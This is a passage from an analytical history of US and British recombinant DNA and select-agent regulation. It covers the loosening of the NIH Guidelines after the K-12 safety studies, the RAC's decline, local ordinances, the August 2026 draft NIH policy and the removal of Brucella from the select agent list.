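The vote is evidence against the view that scientists simply got whatever they asked for. Baltimore and Campbell were among the most eminent molecular biologists, the Reagan administration favoured deregulation, and the RAC had itself put out a voluntary version of the rules two months earlier. It still voted by a large majority to keep them binding. Binding rules did have some advantages for the institutions that had to follow them, though. In a negligence case, a court would probably have taken the Guidelines as the standard of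 care, so a university that followed them had a defence. Federal rules also gave towns less reason to write their own.

That June, the RAC also declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 treaty against such weapons already covered the technique.

### What scientists knew about K-12

Most of those involved say NIH relaxed the rules because K-12 had turned out to be harmless. Some of the evidence predated the Guidelines. In 1975 two British bacteriologists, E. S. Anderson and H. Williams Smith, separately reported tests in which volunteers swallowed K-12. The bacteria disappeared within days and did not settle in the gut.

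Those tests were limited because they involved only a few healthy people. K-12 might survive longer in someone taking antibiotics, who has fewer resident bacteria to crowd it out. Gut bacteria also exchange plasmids, so K-12 might pass its foreign DNA to hardier bacteria before dying out. The weakened vectors that NIH certified were meant to make such transfers less likely.

In 1977 Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who had built the first weakened strain that NIH certified, wrote to Fredrickson about his own experiments and concluded that K-12 with its standard vectors posed no danger to people. Another group circulated a report suggesting that bacteria and higher organisms exchange genes in nature, which would mean that a version of the feared experiment had been happening naturally for a very long time.

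The most important meeting took place at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. This time NIH brought in specialists on infectious disease. They agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not convert K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. They reasoned that a gut bacterium, to be dangerous, must survive the stomach, hold its place in the bowel, resist the body's defences and spread to the next person. K-12 had lost much of this ability over decades in the laboratory, and one added gene would not restore it.

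Viruses were a separate worry that the Falmouth meeting had not covered. A bacterium carrying a virus's DNA might deliver that DNA to parts of the body the virus could not normally reach. American and European virologists discussed this risk at Ascot, England, in January 1978 and concluded that viral DNA inside K-12 was no more dangerous than the virus itself, and usually less so. Like the experts at Falmouth, they based their judgement mostly on older research, and they wanted an experiment to back it up.

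Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH ran that experiment with polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in young hamsters. It was a demanding test because polyoma infects mice very readily and the infection can be detected in their blood. If K-12 carrying all of the virus's DNA could hardly infect a mouse, K-12 carrying a fragment of a less infectious virus should be safer still. According to Fredrickson, one opponent of the research sued to block the study, and in March 1978 a federal court refused to stop it.

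The team first tested the viral DNA without any bacteria. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at infecting mice, though a thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough to infect them. Animals that ate microgram quantities, roughly a thousand times that dose or more, did not become infected. This was reassuring because the most likely laboratory accident was somebody swallowing a contaminated droplet. The team also gave animals K-12 bacteria carrying the viral DNA, and these were far less infectious than the virus.

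However, the team tested only one virus, polyoma, and looked for only one kind of harm. The experiment could not show what would happen if K-12 settled briefly in someone's gut while making a hormone or a toxin. A test on a few hundred animals also could not rule out a rare event, and thousands of laboratories would be repeating the exposure every day.

The dates only partly support the claim that evidence came first. The Falmouth and Ascot meetings both preceded the December 1978 revision, and the team published its polyoma results in 1979, before the larger step of January 1980. But NIH did not settle the plan for its formal risk-assessment programme until September 1979, and it held the programme's first workshop in April 1980, when most K-12 work was already at P1. Talbot writes that support for the changes came "in part" from NIH's risk experiments. The rest came from the meetings and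 from the growing number of laboratories in which nothing had gone wrong.

### Wright and Krimsky's objection

In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, argues that the controversy ended through "the exertion of social interests", not because the evidence had settled the matter or anyone had solved the technical problems. She means the interests of governments, large corporations, new genetic engineering firms, scientists and parts of the public. Her book *Molecular Politics* (1994) goes through the risk meetings one by one.

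Her most damaging material comes from the transcript of a meeting that NIH held in Bethesda in August 1976 to plan risk experiments. The scientists there were choosing a test partly for how its result would look. According to Grist, an environmental magazine, one participant conceded that tests with known pathogens would make more scientific sense but thought them politically unwise. Another wanted "a slick New York Times kind of experiment". A third said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology", and added that a lot of science was at stake.

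Wright also objects to how news of the Falmouth consensus spread. Sherwood Gorbach, who edited the proceedings, wrote to Fredrickson on 14 July 1977 to report the consensus. Ten days later the *New York Times* ran a piece titled "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The proceedings did not appear until May 1978. In the meantime, scientists lobbying against S. 1217 gave legislators reports as soon as they had them, some still in draft. The consensus was also narrower than the headline suggested. The experts had agreed that K-12 would not cause an epidemic, but that did not settle whether it could make a laboratory worker ill or whether other hosts were equally safe.

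Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University who sat on the RAC from 1978 to 1981, reached a similar view. He published a history of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy*, in 1982. He argued that scientists were more confident than their experiments justified. He also thought that the debate had narrowed to laboratory accidents because molecular biologists felt able to answer questions about them.

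Wright has plenty of evidence to draw on about commercial interests. The rules were loosening just as the technique was becoming valuable, and companies had direct access to the officials in charge. Scientists had announced the first human hormone made by bacteria in late 1977, and in June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms. Wright's sources include minutes of meetings between the health department and the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association in October 1978 and May 1979.

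Companies and scientists also warned that strict American rules would let foreign competitors take over the industry. When the Office of Technology Assessment looked for evidence in 1981, it called the information "scanty". It found that two European groups had gained about a year's head start on cloning the hepatitis B virus while Americans were forbidden to try. Some European firms could also use bacterial species that were off limits in the United States, and some drug companies had lost time building better containment facilities. These setbacks were real, but they fell far short of losing the industry. If fear of foreign competition moved officials, they were acting on weaker evidence than they had about K-12.

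Britain's advisory group on genetic manipulation included trade union representatives, who spoke for the laboratory workers most likely to be exposed. British policy took its own course for a couple of years, but Britain and the United States moved closer together after 1978. Wright attributes this to commercial pressure, which eventually overcame the unions' reservations. But the findings on K-12 had also reached Britain, where one of the main risk meetings took place. The two governments might well have adopted similar policies based on the same research without any lobbying, so comparing them doesn't show whether commercial pressure or the research was responsible.

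The threat of legislation had faded. In June 1978 Kennedy, Javits and four other senators wrote to Califano acknowledging that a bill was unlikely to pass and asking him to fix the gaps with his existing powers. Six months later NIH substantially relaxed its rules for the first time. Strict rules had helped scientists keep Congress out, but they were less useful for that purpose once legislation was unlikely.

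The team that ran the polyoma experiments published its tests with bacteria, including the tumour tests in hamsters, in *Science* in 1979, and its finding that injected viral DNA was infectious in the *Journal of Virology*. These papers weaken part of the case against the experiments. Grist reports Wright as saying that the weakened bacteria gave some test animals tumours, and adds that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The fairer complaint is about what NIH told reporters. By Grist's account, NIH declared the research "perfectly safe" at a press conference in 1979, which no experiment on one virus could establish.

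The Bethesda remarks also prove less than they seem to, because an experiment chosen for political reasons can still give a true answer. By avoiding tests on known pathogens, the scientists left a good question unanswered, which was whether foreign DNA makes a dangerous organism worse. But the January 1980 revision relaxed the rules for K-12, the organism they did test, and NIH continued to prohibit recombinant DNA from the more dangerous pathogens.

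### How the participants answered

Fredrickson, writing in 1979, instead blamed others for "dangerous overreaction and exploitation" after the scientists' original pause, which he thought was honourable. In his view, the 1976 rules were too strict from the start and later revisions corrected that mistake. Peters and Hogwood expected this kind of correction after hurried government action.

Some of the scientists who had asked for the moratorium in 1974 wrote that their assessment of the risks had changed strikingly after four years of discussion and more than 250 studies using the technique. Scientists who had voluntarily stopped work in 1974 were unlikely to brush aside a hazard in 1978. But the delay had frustrated them for years and some had begun to see commercial prospects, so they were not disinterested. Their change of mind is still better evidence than a company's would be.

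The two sides disagree partly because they are answering different questions. The Office of Technology Assessment separated the size of a risk, which scientists can estimate, from its acceptability, which depends on what people value and who would bear the harm. Fredrickson and Talbot are persuasive about the size of the risk, since nobody has produced a good reason to think that K-12 was as dangerous as the 1976 rules implied. Wright is persuasive about its acceptability, because no experiment could determine how much remaining doubt the public should tolerate, or whether NIH, an agency devoted to promoting research, should decide.

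NIH's choice of which rules to relax, and in what order, also favours a mixed explanation. It first relaxed the rules for K-12, the organism that scientists had studied most. Toxin genes and drug resistance kept their special treatment through 1982, and the RAC refused to make the rules voluntary. New evidence would explain these decisions, but not why NIH stopped keeping a record of nearly all experiments, including those in less familiar hosts, or why it simplified industrial review before anyone on the RAC understood fermentation. Those changes saved trouble for universities, companies and NIH itself, and the K-12 research had little bearing on them.

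### Whether Congress and the press had lost interest

Johnson's briefing lists one day of congressional hearings on genetic engineering in 1975, one in 1976 and 19 in 1977, followed by one in 1978, none in 1979, one in 1980 and two in 1981. The list may be incomplete, but missing records are unlikely to explain such a steep drop. Members of Congress had stopped paying close attention before the first relaxed rules took effect in January 1979, and their attention did not return as NIH relaxed the rules further.

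The subject of the hearings also changed. In 1977 legislators wanted to know whether the research was safe and who should control it. The 1980 hearing was about industrial applications, and the 1981 hearing was about the commercialisation of university research. On 29 January 1980, the day NIH published its relaxed rules for K-12, Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a bill that would have made companies not covered by the Guidelines tell the government about their genetic engineering work. The bill was far milder than S. 1217, and Congress took no action on it.

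Newspapers and magazines were still interested in recombinant DNA. Talbot describes "intense press interest" in its industrial uses and cites seven articles from between February 1980 and March 1981, in *Time*, *Newsweek*, *Life* and *Fortune* among others. One was headlined "Cloning gold rush turns basic biology into big business". These articles suggest that the technique was still famous and that reporters now had a more exciting story to tell about it. But seven examples can't show how much coverage there was overall, or how much the press was still writing about hazards.

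This fits Downs's cycle fairly well, since alarm faded while the subject stayed in view. But the loss of alarm did not necessarily cause the loosening. The RAC published its first draft of relaxed rules in September 1977, during the busiest year of hearings. Scientists wanted the change and had started to argue for it while Congress was watching. If neglect had been the cause, the loosening would also have been less selective.

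Fading attention probably made the later steps easier. NIH had sent the July 1978 draft to more than 2,500 people before the department's hearing on it. The July 1981 exemption was a much bigger concession for K-12 work, and NIH approved it on the basis of a letter from the IBCs and a vote of the RAC. From June 1981, the head of one of NIH's institutes, rather than the NIH director, was responsible for signing the changes. The lack of attention may also explain why NIH could give up its records of experiments so quietly. Keeping a register takes few resources, and a worried legislator would have had an obvious reason to ask for one.

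### Fifty years without the feared epidemic

By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard. Fredrickson reported the same in 1991, and it is still true fifty years after the first Guidelines. No epidemic has come from a harmless laboratory bacterium that acquired a foreign gene, even though students now do recombinant DNA experiments in teaching laboratories and manufacturers have grown recombinant *E. coli* in enormous tanks since the early 1980s to make insulin.

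This is strong evidence that the experts at Falmouth were right about K-12, because an epidemic would have been hard to miss. A mild or occasional illness among laboratory workers would be much easier to overlook, especially after July 1981, when the Guidelines stopped requiring most K-12 experiments to be listed anywhere. The Office of Technology Assessment had anticipated this problem. One of the options it gave Congress was to monitor all recombinant DNA work for a limited number of years so that investigators could trace any long-term harm to its source, but Congress did not take it up.

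Fredrickson warned against judging the people at Asilomar by the good outcome, because they could not have known it. The same caution applies to the officials who relaxed the rules. In January 1980 they had the volunteer tests, the opinions from Falmouth and Ascot, the polyoma results and a few years of uneventful work. This evidence was a reasonable basis for moving a mouse gene in K-12 to P1, but a much poorer one for deciding what NIH no longer needed to know about the other hosts. Fifty years of safe work with K-12 is also weak evidence about experiments on organisms that were dangerous to begin with.

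## 1983 to 2026: what was left of the recombinant DNA rules

After 1982 the Guidelines required little of most laboratories, but NIH never withdrew them, and the institutions it funds must still follow them. The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) lasted better than any other part of the Guidelines.

Loosening the rules had made IBCs more important. NIH had left most review to these local committees, so abolishing them would have meant abolishing the review, and a university that dropped its own would have risked its grants. Institutions also found other uses for a committee they had to keep. Many IBCs now review all research on pathogens, as NIH (2019) noted, although the Guidelines do not require it.

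NIH has sometimes added to the rules. In April 2024 it set minimum containment for organisms with gene drives, which are engineered to pass a gene to nearly all their offspring, and gave IBCs and biosafety officers further duties. Institutions must also publish the minutes of every IBC meeting held since 1 June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The publication requirement came amid renewed political interest in laboratory accidents, but the gene drive rules came without anything like the alarm of 1976, so specialists left to manage the rules can evidently tighten them as well as loosen them.

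### The RAC and gene therapy

The RAC fared worse than the IBCs. With most laboratory work off its agenda, it turned to outdoor releases of modified organisms and to gene therapy, which means putting genes into patients. The public still feared outdoor releases, and for several years this held up the field test of a bacterium modified to protect crops from frost, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*. Regulators with their own legal powers, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, later took over most of those decisions.

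The RAC continued to review gene therapy for longer. NIH approved its first gene therapy experiment in 1990, after a subcommittee, the full RAC and the NIH director had each considered it. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) lists the changes that followed. The subcommittee merged into the RAC in 1992. In 1993 members could review single-patient treatments in writing between meetings, and in 1994 they could do the same for types of trial that the RAC had seen often and judged to carry no significant risk. From 1995, trials with no new delivery method or target disease skipped the RAC and went only to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This looks much like the relaxation for K-12, which also began with familiar work.

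In July 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the RAC and leave approval of all gene therapy trials to the FDA. Of the 61 comments that addressed abolition, 41 opposed it, including 10 of the 13 from current or former RAC members. NIH kept the committee but cut it from 25 members to 15 and, as proposed, ended its power to approve trials. Comments on ending that power were almost evenly split, with 23 for and 24 against. All 11 industry comments that took a position wanted RAC approval to end, and all six from patient and consumer groups wanted to keep it.

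NIH argued mainly that its review duplicated the FDA's. Congress had given the FDA authority to approve or stop a trial, whereas NIH could only set conditions on its funding. Opponents replied that the FDA did not routinely weigh ethical questions and could ignore the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) if the committee had no vote. NIH offered to continue public discussion of novel trials and to provide a public database of all trials, including the harms they caused.

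The RAC lost its vote on gene therapy trials in 1997. Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The worst failure exposed after his death was that researchers in other trials had not reported hundreds of serious adverse events to NIH on time, although a rule that had been in force throughout required them to. NIH then restored part of the oversight it had given up. In 2000 it began requiring the RAC's review to finish before a trial enrolled anyone, but it did not give the committee its vote back.

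Case-by-case review ended in stages. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, which NIH had asked for advice, recommended that the RAC review only exceptional trials. From 2016 the RAC generally reviewed a trial only if a local oversight body asked it to and NIH agreed. Few trials reached the RAC after that.

In April 2019 NIH stopped requiring researchers to register gene therapy trials with it or send it annual reports and reports of adverse events, all of which the FDA already received. The RAC lost its remaining roles under the Guidelines and became the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which was assigned to discuss emerging biotechnologies in general.

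NIH received 43 comments on the proposal, and most of the favourable ones welcomed an end to double reporting. Some people objected that gene editing had brought new unknowns, and that no other body discussed trials in public as the RAC had. A few said that IBCs lacked the expertise to judge clinical trials and relied on the RAC for guidance. NIH answered that IBCs had always been responsible for biosafety review of these trials and would continue to be. It also said there was too little evidence to justify treating gene therapy differently from other clinical research. The burden of proof had thus moved to the objectors by 2019, after resting in 1976 on researchers who wanted a rule relaxed.

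Some respondents also objected that the Guidelines protected the RAC's functions better than a charter would. NIH replied that charters were the normal place for such functions. The respondents had a point, because an agency can rewrite a charter without asking for comments, and the charter of a committee like this one lapses after two years unless it is renewed.

Duplication is a good reason to stop sending the same adverse event report to two agencies, but a weaker reason to end public review, because the FDA considers trial applications in confidence. NIH also stopped updating the public database, although in 1996 it had offered the database as a way to stay accountable once the RAC no longer approved trials.

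### Cambridge, Massachusetts

This loosening could not repeal a city's own law. After Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, seven residents with no background in biological research spent four months hearing evidence in 1976. They recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with some additions. The city council agreed by a 9–0 vote on 7 February 1977.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the Guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. It banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment. Laboratories had to test their new organisms for antibiotic resistance and try to detect whether bacteria had escaped into workers' intestines. A city committee could inspect laboratories, violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close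 their facilities. If NIH lowered the containment required for an experiment below its June 1976 level, researchers in Cambridge still needed the city committee's approval.

The council later reversed that last provision. Under the City of Cambridge's revised ordinance, *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), an NIH amendment counts as approved unless the commissioner acts on it within 60 days. The ordinance also replaces the antibiotic and intestinal tests with a general duty to provide medical surveillance. But the council added a provision that if NIH abolishes its Guidelines, the version then in effect remains law in Cambridge.

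Every laboratory using recombinant DNA now needs an annual city permit, and work at BL4, the containment level for the most dangerous agents, is forbidden. The daily fine has risen only from $200 in 1977 to $300, although inflation alone would have taken it above $1,000, and it is unlikely to deter a drug company. The city's real leverage is its power to refuse or revoke a permit, and to close a laboratory without a prior hearing if a violation poses an immediate and severe threat.

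Permit applicants submit floor plans, a safety manual and a training programme, according to the Cambridge Biosafety Committee's *Policies and Procedures* (2017), and then city officials visit. Each IBC needs two community members with no professional or financial tie to the institution. A laboratory planning work at biosafety level 3 must hire an outside specialist to check the facility and must give 30 days' notice before the work starts. A separate city regulation extends the permit system to unmodified biological agents.

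The city still uses these powers. The Cambridge Biosafety Committee's *Agenda* (2026) for 10 September lists visits to four laboratories in August, including those of AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson. The committee accepted photographs for two other sites, which were only expanding or reopening space. In March it inspected a new biosafety level 3 laboratory for GSK.

Public alarm had died down by the 1980s, so it can't explain why the rules lasted. They lasted partly because permit holders fund the programme through fees of $325 to $1,300 a year, and partly because the industry tolerates it. Lipson and Chalfen (2000), in *Local recombinant DNA ordinance*, counted more than 40 firms working under the ordinance, and the local newspaper Cambridge Day (2026) reported 130 companies with permits. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city committee, told the paper that clear local rules helped attract Biogen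 in 1983. Lipson's position gives him a reason to think so, and many firms came to be near Harvard and MIT, but the rules plainly did not drive the industry away. Bob Neer, a resident who helped write the rules for companies, said they turned out to be "pretty easy to follow". That may better explain the industry's tolerance, since companies have little reason to spend money lobbying against rules that are cheap to comply with.

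Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws on DNA research, some long after the controversy. Arlington adopted its Board of Health's *Biosafety and Recombinant DNA Regulations* (2012) 35 years after Cambridge passed its ordinance. Boston requires annual permits for recombinant DNA work at biosafety level 2 and for all work at levels 3 and 4, according to the Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Safety*. Local laws apply only within their own borders, so a company can avoid them by renting a building in a nearby town without such rules.

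### Britain's use of workplace safety law

Britain avoided that problem by using national law. The Health and Safety (Genetic Manipulation) Regulations took effect in August 1978 under a 1974 act that makes every employer responsible for protecting staff and the public from the hazards of its work. Anyone planning genetic manipulation had to notify the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety, and the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. This duty applied to private companies as well as universities, and ignoring it was an offence. Ministers already had the power to make these regulations under the 1974 act, so Britain never had a fight like the one over S. 1217.

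Containment became less strict even with the law in place. In 1979 the advisory group adopted a scheme based on a proposal by Sydney Brenner, who had argued for biological containment at Asilomar. The scheme rated each experiment by how likely the organism was to reach a person, how likely the foreign gene was to work in the body, and how much harm it could do. As a result, much of the work moved to lower containment. In 1984 the government replaced the group with a committee under the Health and Safety Executive.

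The duty to notify the regulator survived, but it is lighter for safer work. Under the current regulations, made in 2014, a laboratory doing only the lowest-risk work notifies the regulator once, before it first uses the premises. The next class of work needs its own notification, and the two most hazardous classes need the regulator's consent.

The rules for the experiment with mouse DNA in E. coli K-12 now differ widely from place to place. A laboratory in most American towns can still do it without telling anyone, but one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, needs a permit. In Britain, a laboratory must first notify the authorities of its premises, write a risk assessment and take a local safety committee's advice on it.

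British scientists wanted lighter rules as much as American scientists did, and they got lower containment requirements on much the same evidence. Yet the British regulator still has a record of which premises do the work, while NIH had given up its records by 1981. The legal basis probably made a difference, since an inspectorate that already visits workplaces can use a list of them. Another possible cause is a European directive that required member states to have such rules from 1990, so Britain could not have dropped them on its own for three decades.

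### The draft policy of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, NIH published a draft replacement for the Guidelines. The draft would move NIH's rules closer to the British approach in one respect, by regulating research according to its hazard rather than mainly according to whether someone has altered the DNA. Compliance would remain a condition of funding. Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, had asked for a policy that applied to everyone and for Congress to write it into law, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026), but NIH can do neither by itself. The draft would cover all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects funded by others, but it would still not cover companies with no NIH funding.

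Review would have three tiers. According to CITI Program (2026), which trains researchers in compliance, both NIH and the IBC would have to approve work on new or emerging agents that have no risk group or recommended containment level. Most other research would go to the full IBC. One member or a small group could approve the lowest tier, which NIH says would include work with well-characterised cell lines and with toxin proteins that are not on the select agent list. These reviewers could send a project to the full committee, but only if they noticed a problem with it, as one member of the full RAC once did with the undeclared neurotoxin.

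Approvals would last up to three years. Institutions could also do covered research only with an NIH-approved written assurance that they comply, renewed every four years. Currently, they register their IBC and update its membership each year. The assurance would give NIH a clearer opportunity to refuse permission, provided it examines what institutions submit.

The incident rules would change as follows:

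| Incident | Current Guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Actual or possible exposure at biosafety level 3 or 4 | Tell NIH immediately | Tell NIH within 24 hours; full report within 30 days |
| Clear exposure at level 2 | Tell NIH immediately | Tell NIH if it needs treatment specific to the agent, may have caused an infection or could endanger the community; otherwise handle it locally |
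| Research without required IBC approval | Tell NIH within 30 days | Tell NIH, whatever the biosafety level |
| Accident with an unmodified pathogen | Not covered | Covered, under the same tests |
| Public access | On request to NIH | Institution posts the report, including reports that NIH does not receive |

NIH would therefore receive reports of fewer minor accidents with modified organisms, while the public could read about more of them. Campus safety managers had asked for risk-based reporting, according to NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026), and the draft largely adopts it. They had also suggested anonymous reporting so that people would not fear punishment. The draft instead proposes a national centre to collect confidential, voluntary reports of near misses, which NIH would not use against an institution if no infection or release had occurred.

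Publication would depend heavily on the institutions. The draft template from NIH (2026) requires a plain-language account of the accident, its root cause and a plan to fix that cause. Institutions could not black out information that is already public, such as the name of the agent or the lead scientist. But each institution would make its own redactions for trade secrets and security, whereas NIH now decides what to withhold when someone requests a report. Institutions would have to keep the reports online for at least five years. A university that must publish reports of its own accidents may become slower to classify something as an accident.

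Two provisions extend earlier changes to gene therapy oversight. The first would let research that another federal agency regulates proceed under that agency's oversight once it had the necessary clearances. This applies the earlier argument about duplicated oversight to the whole policy. The second would narrow the role of IBCs, which today must approve every trial that transfers genes into people. They would review only trials with higher-risk features, such as products that can replicate or that patients might shed. In 2019 NIH cited IBC review of all gene therapy trials as a reason the RAC was no longer needed, so this would be the second time NIH has cut back a safeguard it had cited when removing an earlier one. The new limit may still be sensible, since a product that cannot spread endangers only the patient, and protecting patients is mainly the job of the FDA and ethics committees.

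The microbiologists NIH consulted disagreed about dropping modified plants from the rules. According to NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), some thought institutional biosafety committees shouldn't be responsible for plants, while others warned of a gap in oversight for plant research that doesn't need a Department of Agriculture permit.

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. The draft has no force until NIH publishes a final version, and NIH plans to allow six months between publication and the effective date. On that timetable, the existing Guidelines will apply until at least April 2027. Cambridge will then have to decide how the change affects its own law. The city's definition of the Guidelines includes later "substitutions", which suggests that the new policy would replace them. But if the city treats the replacement as an abolition, the old Guidelines, including the rules on modified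 plants, will stay in force there.

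## 2002 to 2026: agents leave and join the select agent list

Congress first ordered a list of dangerous pathogens in a 1996 law, after an Ohio man obtained plague bacteria by mail order, but that law regulated only shipments. After letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 also regulated everyone who possesses or uses a listed agent, including the companies that the NIH Guidelines did not cover.

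### How the programme works

Two agencies run the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, handles agents that threaten people. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, handles those that threaten livestock and crops. They share responsibility for "overlap" agents such as anthrax, which infects both people and cattle.

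A laboratory that wants a listed agent must first register with the Federal Select Agent Program. It tells the programme which agents it wants, who will handle them, in which rooms and for what purpose, and inspectors visit before it may acquire anything. Registration normally lasts three years. According to the programme, 230 organisations were registered at the end of 2024, of which 36 percent were universities and 29 percent were state and local government laboratories. In the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024), CDC estimated that registering takes 12 hours of work a week for eight months and costs about $29,000.

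The FBI checks the records of everyone who applies for access and repeats the check every three years. It looks for anything that disqualifies an applicant by statute, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful immigration status. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval, and the FBI had ruled out 18 applicants that year. A records check can't identify someone with a clean record and bad intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax for his job, sent the anthrax letters.

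Since 2012, the Tier 1 category has covered the most dangerous agents, those whose misuse could cause mass casualties or economic disaster. Laboratories that hold them must also assess each worker's suitability themselves, enrol staff in an occupational health programme and meet stricter physical security standards.

The programme must approve each transfer of a listed agent in advance, and laboratories must report any theft, loss or release immediately. A release includes any accident that exposes a worker, such as a needlestick. Certain experiments also need permission, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors rely on. The programme received two requests for restricted experiments in 2024 and approved both.

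Inspectors made 196 visits that year. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* divides violations into low, moderate and serious. An organisation with serious violations may agree to a corrective plan, lose its registration or face civil fines. The 2002 act set the maximum fine at $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation. Holding a listed agent without registering is a crime. The programme seldom uses its harsher powers. In 2024 it did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one organisation for an investigation that could lead to fines.

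The best-known penalty involved *Brucella*, a group of bacteria that later left the list. A worker caught brucellosis in a Texas A&M University laboratory in 2006. The university did not report the infection for more than a year, and it paid a $1 million penalty in 2008.

### Criteria and the two-yearly review

Under the 2002 act, the health department must consider how an agent affects human health, how contagious it is and how it spreads, and whether vaccines and treatments work against it. It may add other criteria, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people. The Department of Agriculture uses similar criteria for agents that affect animals and plants, and also considers the effect on sales of farm products.

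In 2018 Congress gave the Department of Agriculture another criterion for listing agents, which the health department does not have. According to APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024), the Department of Agriculture must now consider whether listing an agent would substantially harm research on the disease it causes, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off. Congress openly made the burden on research a lawful reason for removing an agent.

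Both departments must review and republish their lists at least every two years, but in practice they take much longer. After APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Possession, Use, and Transfer* (2005), the agencies completed reviews in 2008, 2012, 2017 and 2024. The last review began publicly in March 2020, when the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2020) requested comments. A federal expert committee then met seven times that year to review the comments CDC received, but the agencies proposed nothing until January 2024.

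APHIS considers the deadline met because it started the review within two years of finishing the previous one. Listed agents stay on the list when a review is late, so delay favours keeping controls. Under a rule with an expiry date, delay would instead let the controls lapse.

### Changes to the list

These are the main changes since the 2002 act:

| Date | Removed or made easier to hold | Added or made harder to hold |
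|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | None | First list under the act, in interim rules |
| October 2005 | None | Reconstructed 1918 influenza virus |
| October 2012 | The fungi that cause valley fever, herpes B virus, Shiga toxin and several livestock viruses, among others; the West African type of monkeypox virus became exempt | SARS, Chapare and Lujo viruses; Tier 1 created |
| September 2016 | None | An anthrax-like form of *Bacillus cereus*, placed directly in Tier 1 |
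| January 2017 | None; the agencies did not adopt proposed removals, including three *Brucella* species | None |
| November 2021 | None | Laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses |
| December 2024, in force 16 January 2025 | Three *Brucella* species, African horse sickness virus and a crop pathogen; higher exclusion limit for conotoxins | Nipah virus moved to Tier 1 |

The 2012 revision followed a 2010 order from President Obama. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, the order called for the agencies to rank the agents by risk, consider shortening the list and set security standards for the riskiest agents. The revision therefore deliberately removed some agents and tightened control of others. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) required anyone holding one of the three newly listed viruses to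 tell CDC by 4 December.

Valley fever shows why an agent might not belong on the list. The fungi that cause it live in the soil of the American Southwest, where people catch it by breathing dust. APHIS says that research increased after the fungi came off the list and that doctors now know the disease better. It gives no figures for research before and after, and it made the claim while arguing for another removal.

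In January 2016 the agencies proposed removing the three *Brucella* species, the bacteria that cause Q fever and epidemic typhus, and a weakened strain of anthrax. They dropped these removals in 2017. The final rules left the list unchanged and added requirements for proving that a sample is dead before it leaves containment. In 2014 workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox on NIH's campus, and in 2015 the Army had admitted that one of its laboratories had mistakenly shipped live anthrax for years. These accidents may well have made any removal harder to defend, although the proposed removals had little to do with them.

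The agencies can add an agent quickly. CDC listed the SARS hybrids on 17 November 2021 and explained its decision in a final rule published in March 2023. But removing *Brucella* took almost five years from the first request for comments, not counting the attempt abandoned in 2017. Removal would have been quicker if fading attention were enough to get an agent off the list.

### The case for removing *Brucella*

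*Brucella* bacteria cause miscarriages in cattle, pigs, goats and sheep, and a fever in people that can last for months. The American military made a weapon from one species in the 1950s. By July 2024, 112 of the programme's 236 registered organisations had registered for at least one of the three listed species, which were the agents most often registered with CDC.

CDC justified the removal by noting that brucellosis rarely kills, rarely spreads between people, and can be treated with antibiotics. APHIS added that an attacker would need a high concentration of *B. abortus*, the cattle species, to cause disease. Modern farming also limits the spread of all three species between herds. Both agencies considered a large attack unlikely.

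They also argued that the listing did harm. According to APHIS, the rules had effectively prevented vaccine trials in which animals infect one another naturally, and had limited studies of large animals. Few couriers would carry the bacteria, so shipping cost too much for many laboratories. Ranchers wanted better diagnostic tests, because the current ones sometimes give false positives, and researchers wanted a way to vaccinate wildlife.

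Few commenters opposed removing *Brucella* species from the list. In 2020 CDC received 335 comments, of which 325 supported removing at least one species and two supported keeping them. In 2024 all 37 comments to CDC on the question favoured removal. APHIS received 55 in favour and two against. One opponent wanted to wait for a better vaccine and described an incident abroad in which more than 300 veterinary workers had reportedly been exposed while vaccinating cattle. APHIS replied that antibiotics were widely available in the United States and deaths were rare. The other opponent claimed that *B. abortus* was not a real disease and was a pretext for killing bison.

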